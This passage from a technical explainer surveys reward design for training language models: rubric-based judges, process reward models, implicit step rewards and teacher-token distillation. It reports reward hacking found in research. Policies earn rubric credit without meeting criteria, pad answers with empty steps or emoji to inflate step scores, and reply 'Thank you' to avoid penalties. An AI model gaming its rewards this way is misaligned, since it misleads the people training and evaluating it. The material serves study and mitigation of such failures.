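| ROUGE-L | 40.7% | 41.7% | 182 |
| Imitating the reference answers | 14.1% | 13.4% | 146 |

The policy trained with GRM-llama-3B learned to write longer and longer answers, which GPT-4 rated highly but human raters did not. Using only a language-model judge would not have revealed this overoptimisation. The human ratings cover only 150 prompts and came from four of the paper's authors, though they could not see which model had written each answer.

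PrefBERT's advantage may come from the reference answers rather than its size or training data, because a reference shows roughly how long a good answer should be. The references are also a hidden cost, since the training set had one for each of its roughly 29,500 prompts. An insurer with an archive of good summaries already has references, but one without an archive would have to pay experts or use a stronger model to write them.

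### Where the other labels come from

Most of these methods rely on many more labels than their headline numbers suggest.

| Method | Labels in the main result | What else it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 3,000 pairs | 400,000 general labelled pairs |
| GFRIEND | 3,000 pairs | Example reasoning, of unstated amount and origin |
| Synthetic hidden states | 1,000 pairs | No further labels for the scorer |
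| ActiveUltraFeedback | 40,000 pairs | A language model that provides every label |
| TinyRM | 42,000 to 183,000 pairs per subject | Nothing further, as all the pairs are public |
| PrefBERT | 19,000 public ratings | About 29,500 reference answers to train the policy |

The first three methods in the table also start from Llama models that Meta had already trained on human preferences, using data it has not fully disclosed. Their small label counts therefore exclude an unknown number of earlier labels.

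Inherited labels are most useful when the new task resembles the old ones. Two open judges trained on general data, Prometheus 2 and GenRM, scored 72% and 75% on RewardBench but only 63% and 65% on GFRIEND's medical pairs. GPT-4o scored about 80% on both, which suggests that the medical pairs are not simply harder.

An insurer would probably face a similar drop. General preference data can train a scorer to prefer clear, relevant summaries, but not to identify which policy clause applies to a burst pipe. The insurer's own labels are therefore most useful on pairs of equally well-written summaries that differ in the facts or the clause they cite.

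## Written criteria and language-model judges

An insurer that wants its summaries to cite the right clause can write that requirement down and prompt a language model to check every summary against it, instead of conveying it through thousands of preference pairs. A language model that grades another model's output is usually called a judge, and the written list of criteria it applies is called a rubric.

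*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) traces the idea to Anthropic's Constitutional AI of 2022. Anthropic wrote a list of principles, and a language model produced harmlessness labels by choosing the answer in each pair that better followed them. Researchers now call this approach reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The same principles applied to every prompt, and a reward model trained partly on these labels scored the policy's rollouts during reinforcement learning. Rubric-based training usually has separate criteria for each prompt, and the judge scores the rollouts directly.

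### From criteria to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, started with about 20,000 prompts in medicine and another 20,000 in science, most of them with a reference answer to work from. For each prompt, a strong language model read the reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. An answer earns the points for a pitfall by avoiding the error. During training, the policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini decided whether each answer met each criterion:

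reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Suppose the insurer trains a model to answer customers who ask why a payment was smaller than their claim. The judge scores two replies against a rubric with four requirements and one pitfall.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains that the excess reduced the payment | 1.0 | 1 | 1 |
| Names the clause that sets the excess | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
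| Says how to appeal, and by when | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Uses plain language | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids promising money that the file does not support | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward | | 0.81 | 0.75 |

The weights add up to 3.6. Reply A earns 2.9, so its score is 2.9 / 3.6 = 0.81. Reply B earns 2.7, which gives 0.75. A reply that said only "Thank you for your message" would still score 0.33, because it uses plain language and promises nothing. These easily earned points don't affect GRPO, which compares answers to the same prompt, but they make the average reward overstate quality.

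Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and having it combine the criteria into one mark from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, but a single mark doesn't show which criterion an answer failed.

### One score for the whole answer

The table shows the insurer's staff that reply A lacks a clause and reply B makes a false promise, but the model being trained receives much less information. If the group contained only these two replies, GRPO would give every token of reply A an advantage of 1 and every token of reply B an advantage of −1. The optimiser would then make B's correct clause less probable along with its false promise. If the judge missed the false promise, reply B would score 1.0 and the two advantages would swap signs. Fan and Yoon (2026) point out in *MetaRubric* that correcting a single wrong verdict can reverse an update in this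 way.

A rubric reward is sparse unless it scores parts of the answer separately, though some researchers call it dense because it can take many values. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) use the term this way in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, while noting that all the tokens in an answer share one advantage.

Graded scores produce fewer ties. Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a small model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the team turned the explanations into four weighted criteria. The reward combined a judge's score on these criteria with an automatic measure of the search results. All eight rollouts tied in 56% of groups, compared with 93.5% under a pass-or-fail reward, and the trained model found the answer among the top three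 results up to 6% more often. The automatic measure needed known answers to about 79,000 training questions, so the expert grades were only a small part of the supervision.

Two methods link the verdict on each criterion to the relevant tokens. *CoCA* (2026) gives each criterion its own positive or negative credit and distributes it over those tokens. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) marks which tokens each criterion concerns, from a few for a clause number to the whole answer for tone. Either method could assign most of reply B's penalty to its false promise.

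### What rubric training has achieved

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. They tested it on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a mark from 1 to 10, without a rubric | 23.9% |
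| Judge compares the answer with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

Good reference answers seem to matter more than whether a person or a model writes the rubric. Rubrics written without them were barely better than direct comparison with a reference. An organisation with an archive of good replies can therefore have a model draft the criteria and its experts correct them.

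The weights mattered little. In a separate test, removing the labels from the rubrics raised the score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were too vague, because it is hard for a model to predict which mistakes matter. An insurer can instead take its pitfalls from real complaints.

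Machine-written rubrics also need proofreading. One science prompt asked how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", affect solubility, and the rubric gave credit for explaining what immulcifiers do.

In the paper's main HealthBench comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the trained models, so part of the gain may come from learning what GPT-4o-mini overrates. The paper's other main test, GPQA-Diamond, uses multiple-choice science questions, so it doesn't have this problem. Training with rubrics beat training with a judge that had no rubric by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

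Rubrics make judges more accurate, especially small ones. Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, gave an open judge with 30 billion weights a rubric for each question about an image. Its average accuracy on five tests rose from 71.7% to 74.8%, close to GPT-5.4's. Without a rubric, telling it to reason step by step reduced its accuracy to 69.2%.

Scale AI, where Gunjal and colleagues work, also tried the method on legal analysis with only 51 training cases. The judge checked whether an open model with 4 billion weights identified the winning side, applied the right statute and covered the facts. Training raised the model's accuracy from 71.79% to 79.49%, while the much larger GPT-4.1 scored 76.92% without training. Scale reports a test set of 41 cases, but these percentages match 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39. If so, the trained model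 would have got three more cases right than before training and one more than GPT-4.1. The experiment shows that such a small project is feasible, but the differences are too small to show that the trained model is better than GPT-4.1.

### Checking free-form answers against a reference

Some tasks have a correct answer that a simple program can't recognise. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that only 45.4% of exam questions across many subjects had answers that fixed rules could check. They trained a verifier, a model that takes the question, the expert's answer and the last step of the policy's solution and outputs whether the two answers match. The verifier has 7 billion weights and was trained on 160,000 judgements from a model ten times larger. The reward can be binary or the probability the verifier assigns to a match.

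The table shows the accuracy of a policy with 7 billion weights after training on 30,000 questions.

| Training method | School maths | College subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.4% | 15.0% |
| Imitating the reference answers | 45.7% | 23.1% |
| Fixed rules | 58.5% | 26.3% |
| Large judge, yes or no | 61.6% | 28.4% |
| Small verifier, yes or no | 63.0% | 28.1% |
| Small verifier, probability | 62.9% | 30.0% |

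The fixed rules gave credit whenever the reference answer appeared anywhere in the output, and training on more questions with them lowered accuracy on college subjects, from 26.2% with 20,000 questions to 16.9% with 100,000. With the small verifier, accuracy rose from 30.8% to 35.0%. The large judge used to train the verifier also graded these tests, but its verdicts agreed closely with GPT-4o's.

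Su and colleagues have released the verifier, so another organisation wouldn't have to repeat the 160,000 judgements, but it would still need a reference answer for every training prompt. Where only part of an answer has a reference, a rubric can cover the rest. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which a mixture of checkable and rubric rewards worked better than either alone.

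*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to choose a scorer for each prompt. The agent either picks one from its library or adds one by downloading a public reward model or writing a checking program. It tests new scorers before using them. Training with these scorers raised Qwen3-8B's average score on nine maths, coding, translation and chat benchmarks from 29.1 to 47.2, compared with 45.9 when GPT-5 judged every answer and 44.4 when the researchers chose the scorers.

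Nearly two-thirds of the gain over the untrained model came from two maths benchmarks, and some of it probably came from formatting. Policies trained with three ordinary reward models scored zero on one of these benchmarks because they put every answer in a box, although the instructions asked for a different marker. On chat, where no program can check the answer, the GPT-5 judge did better than RLAR, though GPT-5 also graded that test. RLAR is most useful for a mixture of tasks, because an organisation with one task can choose a scorer once, by hand.

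### What a judge costs and what it prefers

Every rollout needs at least one judge call. Take the insurer's small run of 76,800 summaries, and suppose that each call reads 3,000 tokens and writes 300. At the prices that Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, list, GPT-4o-mini would cost about $48 for the whole run and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about $1,040. The cheaper sum would pay for fewer than ten expert labels at $5 each. Checking five criteria in separate calls would nearly quadruple it, because the judge would read the claim five times. (A probe on the policy's own hidden states needs no such calls.)

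Larger runs with stronger judges use many more tokens and GPU-hours. Feng and colleagues used about 120 million tokens and 288 GPU-hours for 80 steps with GPT-5 as the judge, compared with 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU-hours for RLAR. The GPUs probably spent the extra time waiting for verdicts.

Judges can also be biased by an answer's formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five models on pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and bullet points. Four of the models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time. Two people chose it 57% of the time on average, but they judged only 30 pairs. The order of the two answers, a known source of bias in earlier judges, had little effect. An insurer can remove formatting before the judge reads an answer, unless the formatting is part of the task.

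Length is harder to correct. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen model trained with the GPT-5 judge wrote answers 48% longer than the one trained with RLAR. A length penalty could shorten answers, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can push a model toward another, such as flattery or a confident tone. It also cites two length corrections for reward models that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

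### Meeting the letter of the rubric

A policy can learn to get credit from the judge without meeting the criterion. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything the criterion required, leaving only general remarks. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. In one example, the criterion was to ask where the patient lived, and the judge gave credit to an answer that only mentioned that guidelines differ by region.

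Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this during training. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check the criteria for which the policy had newly earned credit. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts. With GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, gave credit for something the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. The first kind is the easiest to prevent, because a criterion such as "Names the clause and explains the excess" can be split into two.

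But a better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy trained with the stronger judge against the untrained model. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of medical prompts, but without the rubric the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% for being accurate or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. An insurer can at least give substantial weight to a criterion such as "contains no statement that the file doesn't support".

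Yang and colleagues tried a simple remedy, which was to drop a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step, using the same selection for every answer in a group. A trick that satisfies one vague criterion then raises the reward only some of the time. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and graded it every 20 steps with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

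| | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Average, steps 400–600 | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't stop it. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers made the medical average worse, at 27.0. Stopping training at the best score would have beaten all of these averages, and finding that point requires only occasional grading by a stronger judge. If the insurer graded 100 held-out claims every 20 steps of a 300-step run, the 1,500 calls would cost about $20 at Claude Sonnet 4.6's prices. The insurer should first check that judge against human labels.

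Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using a judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric, relative to the probability with it. In all four of their main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the stronger judges' scores were highest.

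Fan and Yoon changed the scoring instead. Their judge gives three marks for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest mark counts. A small second model must also answer factual questions using only the policy's answer, so vague answers lose points. Compared with an ordinary judge, the full method raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, but raised scores on the harder HealthBench questions by only about 3 points. The method also revises the rubric during training, so these gains can't all be attributed to the three marks.

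### Revising the rubric during training

A fixed rubric can be too strict early in training, when every answer fails, and too easy later, when every answer passes. In both cases all the answers get the same score, which gives GRPO no training signal. Each training step in *EvoRubrics* (2026) therefore includes an update to the model that writes the criteria. *RARE* (2026) replaces only the criteria that the policy has mastered, and keeps the number of criteria and the maximum score the same. *EvoLM* (2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the policy. It uses no outside labels, and its judge has only 1.7 billion weights. *RubricArmor* (2026) checks the rubric for defects before training starts.

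Revising criteria can make them easier to check. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), the share of criteria that named a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% at step 50 to 18.0% at step 700. The rubric for one geometry problem came to include the exact intermediate equation that a solution should reach.

*EvoRubric* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. The policy writes eight answers to a prompt, then proposes new criteria based on them. A frozen copy of the original model rejects invalid criteria, and the policy earns a reward for criteria that distinguish between the answers and agree with its other proposals. A separate, fixed judge scores the answers. The table shows average scores on five medical, writing and science benchmarks over three training runs.

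| Rubric | 8 billion weights | 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.30 | 54.53 |
| Fixed | 52.90 | 59.05 |
| Revised by an untrained model | 53.19 | 59.07 |
| Revised by the policy, which also trains on writing criteria | 56.28 | 61.13 |

Revising the rubric with an untrained model of the same size added almost nothing. Revision improved results only when the policy also learned to write criteria, which makes training considerably more complicated. A fixed rubric alone produced more than half of the total gain, so a small team can reasonably start with one and rewrite it by hand when the policy begins to exploit it.

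## Rewards for each step of an answer

Most rubric rewards still reduce an answer to one score. When the answer is a chain of steps, such as a calculation or a series of database searches, a scorer can mark each step instead. A process reward model takes the problem and the steps so far and estimates whether the latest step is correct. An outcome reward model learns only from whether the final answer was right.

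### What 800,000 human labels bought

For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), OpenAI paid people to label the steps in a GPT-4 model's solutions to competition maths problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The team used the resulting process reward model for best-of-N selection. They scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities that its steps were correct, so three steps at 0.9 give 0.73, and lowering one of them to 0.2 gives 0.16. The model chose a correct solution on 78.2% of 500 test problems, well above the rates for both an outcome reward model and a majority vote. On questions from recent science and maths exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model and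 61.3% for the majority vote.

The outcome reward model needed no human labels because a program checked the final answers. It had learned from different solutions than the process reward model, so for a fairer test, Lightman and colleagues used their large process reward model as an artificial labeller and trained smaller models on identical solutions. Training on step labels gave better results than training on final-answer labels at every dataset size. The researchers also found that labelling was about 2.6 times as efficient when they mostly chose solutions that an earlier scoring model rated highly but that had wrong answers, a method a small team can also use.

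They did not train a policy, so these results only show that step labels make a scorer better at choosing between solutions.

### Exchanging labels for computing power

*Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces the human labellers with extra generation. A language model writes several continuations from each step of a solution, and a program checks which ones reach the known answer. There are two ways to turn the results into a label:

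soft label = correct continuations / all continuations

hard label = 1 if any continuation is correct, otherwise 0

In the pencil problem, seven of eight continuations from the correct line "60 − 4 = 56" might reach the right answer, which gives a soft label of 0.875 and a hard label of 1. If the line said "60 − 4 = 54", one continuation in eight might still reach the right answer. The soft label would then be 0.125, but the hard label would still be 1. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a mistake, the chance that at least one recovers is 34% with four continuations and 57% with eight. The team checked 160 steps by hand and found that hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more.

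A solution with 10 steps and 8 continuations per step needs 80 extra rollouts. Continuations from later steps are shorter, so together the 80 contain about as much text as 36 full solutions. Labelling 2,000 such solutions would take about as much generation as 72,000 full solutions, close to the 76,800 outputs in the insurer's whole training run. The method also needs a known answer for every problem.

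Training with PPO on these step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, the larger test from which MATH-500 is drawn. Using an outcome reward model instead raised it to 31.3%. The comparison leaves out the computing power used to produce the labels. The team also had the correct answers but did not try rewarding the model directly for reaching them.

The labels are also poor at locating mistakes. ProcessBench tests whether a scorer can find the first error in a solution, and a scorer gets a high F1 score only if it handles both right and wrong solutions well. In *FreePRM* (2025), a 7-billion-weight Qwen maths model trained on Math-Shepherd labels averaged 28.9. On one set of olympiad problems, it recognised 95.0% of the correct solutions but found the error in only 4.0% of the wrong ones. In *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), the same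 base model averaged 57.5 after training on PRM800K. PRM800K is public, so anyone working on maths can start from it, but it contains nothing about insurance.

### Comparing steps with a reference solution

*SPARE* (Rizvi, Zhu and Gurevych, 2025) labels all the steps of a solution in one pass. A language model reads the question, a reference solution and the solution to be marked. For each step, it finds the matching parts of the reference, explains its reasoning and marks the step right or wrong. One step may match several reference steps, so a solution doesn't lose marks for combining two calculations into one line. The method used 2.3 times fewer tokens than labelling by continuations.

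Step labels improved accuracy only slightly over outcome labels. Scorers trained on each kind of label chose among 20 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Replacing outcome labels with step labels raised accuracy from 79.7% to 80.0% on school maths, from 33.4% to 34.9% on questions that combine several facts, and from 41.7% to 43.7% on spatial reasoning. When Rizvi and colleagues used the labels to fine-tune the model, the gains were 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points.

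SPARE is still attractive for an organisation that already has worked solutions. For example, an insurer whose files show how its adjusters calculated each payment can use those calculations as references.

Without a reference, machine labels are much less reliable for some kinds of step. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models that search for documents before they answer, and uses another language model to label the steps. Its researchers agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50 attempts. In a separate check with a stronger model, agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For reasoning steps, the labeller had to decide whether a thought added anything useful.

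### Step scores from final outcomes

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, needed neither step labels nor continuations. They trained a copy of a language model to tell right solutions from wrong ones, then compared it with the original:

step score = β × log(step's probability under the trained copy / step's probability under the original)

β is a scaling constant. The step scores add up to a score for the whole solution, and training makes that total high for right solutions and low for wrong ones. Suppose β is 1, and the copy makes the three lines of the faulty pencil solution 1.5, 1.2 and 0.2 times as probable as the original does. The scores are 0.41, 0.18 and −1.61, so most of the blame falls on the faulty division. The total of −1.02 corresponds to a 26% chance that the solution is right.

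The running total for an unfinished solution is a kind of average of the final scores over every ending the original model could write. It lies between the plain average score and the best one, and it can be computed without generating any of the endings. This follows because, for a whole solution, e^(score/β) is the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. When that ratio is averaged over the original model's possible endings, the factor contributed by the ending averages to 1, which leaves the ratio for the steps so far.

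This holds exactly for the model's own scores, but those scores can be wrong. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that the copy learns from complete solutions but must score incomplete ones. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that scores for single tokens often generalise poorly.

Yuan and colleagues trained their scorers on 33,000 maths problems with eight solutions each. Over several best-of-N tests, their best scorer averaged 50.4%, compared with 47.8% for their own version of Math-Shepherd trained on the same data. Another of their scorers reached 48.4% with 38.8 times less computing power than Math-Shepherd. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels didn't help. However, the original Llama model reached 45.8% when used as a scorer without any of this training, and picking solutions at random would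 have given about 39%. More than half of the best scorer's gain over random picking therefore came from the original model rather than the added training.

PRIME, a method from 2025, uses these scores for reinforcement learning. According to the updated version of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME keeps training the scorer on the outcomes of the policy's latest rollouts and adds the step scores to the outcome reward. In the comparison by Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, a PRIME model averaged 48.9% on five maths tests, and a model trained from the same base with correct answers alone averaged 48.0%. The two used different training recipes, so the gap is weak evidence about the effect of step scores. PRIME also requires pass-or-fail outcomes. The method in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids this requirement by learning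 from pairs of attempts in which one did better.

### Spreading one score over an answer

An organisation that already has an ordinary reward model can get token scores from it without any new labels. (A teacher model or a probe on hidden states can also supply them.) To compute its score, a reward model gives each token an attention weight, which determines how much that token contributes to the next stage of the calculation. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the weights from the last layer to divide up the score:

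token reward = token's share of the attention × score for the whole answer

If an answer scores 2 and one token has 30% of the attention, that token gets a reward of 0.6. The table shows the average reward during PPO training on three tasks.

| Task | One score at the end | Score spread evenly | Score spread by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
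| Replies to a single message | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

For replies, spreading the reward evenly across tokens produced most of the gain, although it adds no information about which tokens mattered. It probably made learning easier for PPO's value network, so the benefit may not carry over to GRPO, which doesn't have a value network.

Attention weights are always positive, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total, and the good and bad parts of an answer are still rewarded or penalized together. *RED* (2024) instead sets each token's reward to the change in the reward model's score when that token is added, which can be negative. But this requires the reward model to score unfinished answers, and such models are usually trained on complete ones.

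### Which extra rewards are safe

Any extra reward risks changing what the policy learns to do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when it leaves the best policy unchanged. Their method, potential-based shaping, assigns a number called a potential to every situation and rewards each move by the change. Without discounting of later rewards, the formula is

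extra reward = potential after the move − potential before the move

Suppose the potential is 0.5 at the prompt, 0.7 after one step, 0.9 after two and 0 once the answer ends. The extra rewards are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.9, which add up to −0.5. Every other answer to the same prompt also starts at 0.5 and ends at 0, so its total falls by the same 0.5, however many steps it has, and the ranking of answers doesn't change.

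Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the task, a designer can't be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. In one example from the 1990s, a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles and collect them indefinitely.

Chan, Sun and colleagues cite this theorem to show that their token rewards are safe, although the potential they use depends on words the policy has not written yet. A simpler reason is that the token rewards add up to the original score, so an answer cannot gain reward by being longer or having more steps.

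Scores from a process reward model usually have no such guarantee, because training adds up the scores instead of the changes from one step to the next. An answer with thirty trivial steps scored 0.9 each therefore gets a total reward of 27, compared with 2.7 for an answer with three good steps at the same score.

### How policies exploit step scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed that rewarding each step can go badly wrong. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model on maths problems with a reward of 5 for a correct answer, and added scores from a process reward model. The policy learned to write long strings of empty steps, some only one word or an emoji. Even these steps scored between 0.1 and 0.2, so adding more always raised the total reward, which reached 146 for one answer.

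Clip and Delta are two attempted fixes. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero, so a step can only lower the total reward or leave it unchanged. Delta subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. Most terms cancel when these differences are added, so the total depends only on the first step's score. This is close to potential-based shaping, except that a first step that looks good can still earn up to 1.

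| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| No training | 24.90% |
| Correct answers only | 30.58% |
| Correct answers and raw step scores | 11.16% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Clip | 30.30% |
| Correct answers and step scores with Delta | 30.68% |
| Correct answers and step scores with both | 31.44% |

The fixes prevented the damage, but even both together beat correct answers alone by less than a point.

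Cheng, Qiao and colleagues judge a solution by its worst step instead of by the sum of its step scores. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the lowest score, and later steps get zero. If only the third step is wrong, for example, the first two steps get the same low score as the third, even though they are correct.

| Step | Score | Sum of scores from this step on | Worst-step rule |
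|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 3, wrong | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |

When the step rewards are summed, the policy learns to write more openings like steps 1 and 2, regardless of what follows. In the team's experiments, it began to describe how it would solve a problem without solving it, and training collapsed after 25 updates. With the worst-step rule, training stayed stable for much longer, but at update 270 the policy started giving replies such as "Thank you." The scorer rates each step without access to later steps, and "Thank you" contains no errors.

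Adding correct answers for 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented this. The table shows the average accuracy of each run's best checkpoint on five maths tests.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Correct answers for all problems | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, and answers for 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

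For the model that scored 53.3, most of the lead over training on all the answers comes from one 40-question test, and the lead on the other four tests is only 0.6 points. The other two models still lead by more than 3 points without that test. A few hundred checkable answers therefore seem to help much more when combined with a good step scorer, although this scorer was trained on PRM800K's human labels.

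*PRPO* (2026) argues that the worst-step rule discards the scorer's information about good steps, and instead adjusts the step scores to agree with the outcome. *Cliff* (2026) has a judge find the first mistake and can give partial credit for the text before it. Correct solutions in its experiments were about 30% of the maximum length, so a long wrong answer could outscore a short right one if each token before the mistake received more than 30% of the reward for a token in a correct solution. Its main experiments set this partial credit to zero.

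Models also exploit process rewards outside maths. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a judge to write critiques like those of human reviewers. Late in training, the judge kept repeating the same critique, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The researchers changed the scoring prompt to check for repetition first.

### Step rewards at equal compute

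In maths, the best argument for step scores is that they speed up training. With them, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues needed about 30% as many updates to match the accuracy of training that rewards correct final answers. A team that already has a suitable scorer should keep most of that saving, because scoring adds little to the compute a rollout needs. A team that has to build a scorer with Math-Shepherd's method could use more compute on labels than it saves in training.

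Agents have more to gain from step rewards because they can take many actions before anyone can check the result. An insurer's agent might take dozens as it opens a policy, searches for earlier claims, requests a repair estimate and calculates a payment. According to *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a single final reward becomes less informative as the number of actions grows. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a data-analysis agent trained with step rewards scored 78.73% on one benchmark and 64.84% on another, higher on both than with outcome rewards alone. With only outcome rewards, its behaviour became less varied and its reward stopped rising after 200 updates. But the step rewards came from a separate model, so the two runs did not cost the same.

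Several methods from late 2026 allow a more equal comparison because they need no separate scorer and no extra rollouts. *AttnSR* (2026) uses the policy's attention to trace which earlier actions its final response relied on, and assigns those actions part of the credit or blame. On ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments, it beat outcome rewards at every checkpoint with 29.9% fewer interactions with the simulation.

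Another approach compares actions taken in similar situations. If several rollouts reach the same search page and those that open the policy document tend to succeed, opening it was probably a good choice. But success also depends on everything the agent does afterwards. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, therefore weight each comparison by its reliability:

weight = variation in results due to the action / total variation in results

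If the choice of action accounts for 0.04 of a total variance of 0.16, the comparison gets a weight of 0.25. This weighting takes almost no computation and improved results for three base models on ScienceWorld, simulated household tasks and simulated online shopping. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead relies more on step comparisons where the policy gave its action a low probability. Its method had the highest average success rates among the methods it tested on the household and shopping tasks.

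These are simulations in which a program can check whether the agent succeeded, and all the methods still need that check. If the insurer's program can check that the final payment was right, the insurer can try the methods without labelling any steps.

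## Rewards for each token from a teacher model

In on-policy distillation, a stronger language model (the teacher) rewards every token generated by the policy in training (the student). The reward is based on the probability that the teacher assigns to that token, so the method needs no labels or trained scorer.

### From probabilities to rewards

Each training step has four parts:

1. The student writes a rollout.
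2. The teacher reads the rollout and computes its own probability for each token, given the text before it. It writes nothing, so it can process all the tokens in parallel.
3. The training program compares each of these probabilities with the student's.
4. The optimiser uses the result as that token's advantage.

The comparison is a log-ratio:

reward for a token = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

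Suppose the student reaches the last line of the pencil problem, "56 ÷ 7 =", and writes 9. The student gave the 9 a probability of 0.6, but the teacher gave it 0.1. The reward is log(0.1 / 0.6), or about −1.8, so the optimiser makes the 9 less probable at that point. If the probabilities were swapped, the reward would be about +1.8, and if they were equal, it would be 0.

If the student then writes "Each pupil gets 9", the teacher will probably give this 9 a high probability, because it follows from the previous line. The final answer is wrong, but the faulty division has already been penalised. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) shows the same pattern in a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, which the student treated as plain arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final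 answer.

Averaged over the tokens the student might choose, the reward is the negative of the reverse KL divergence:

reverse KL = sum over tokens of student's probability × log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

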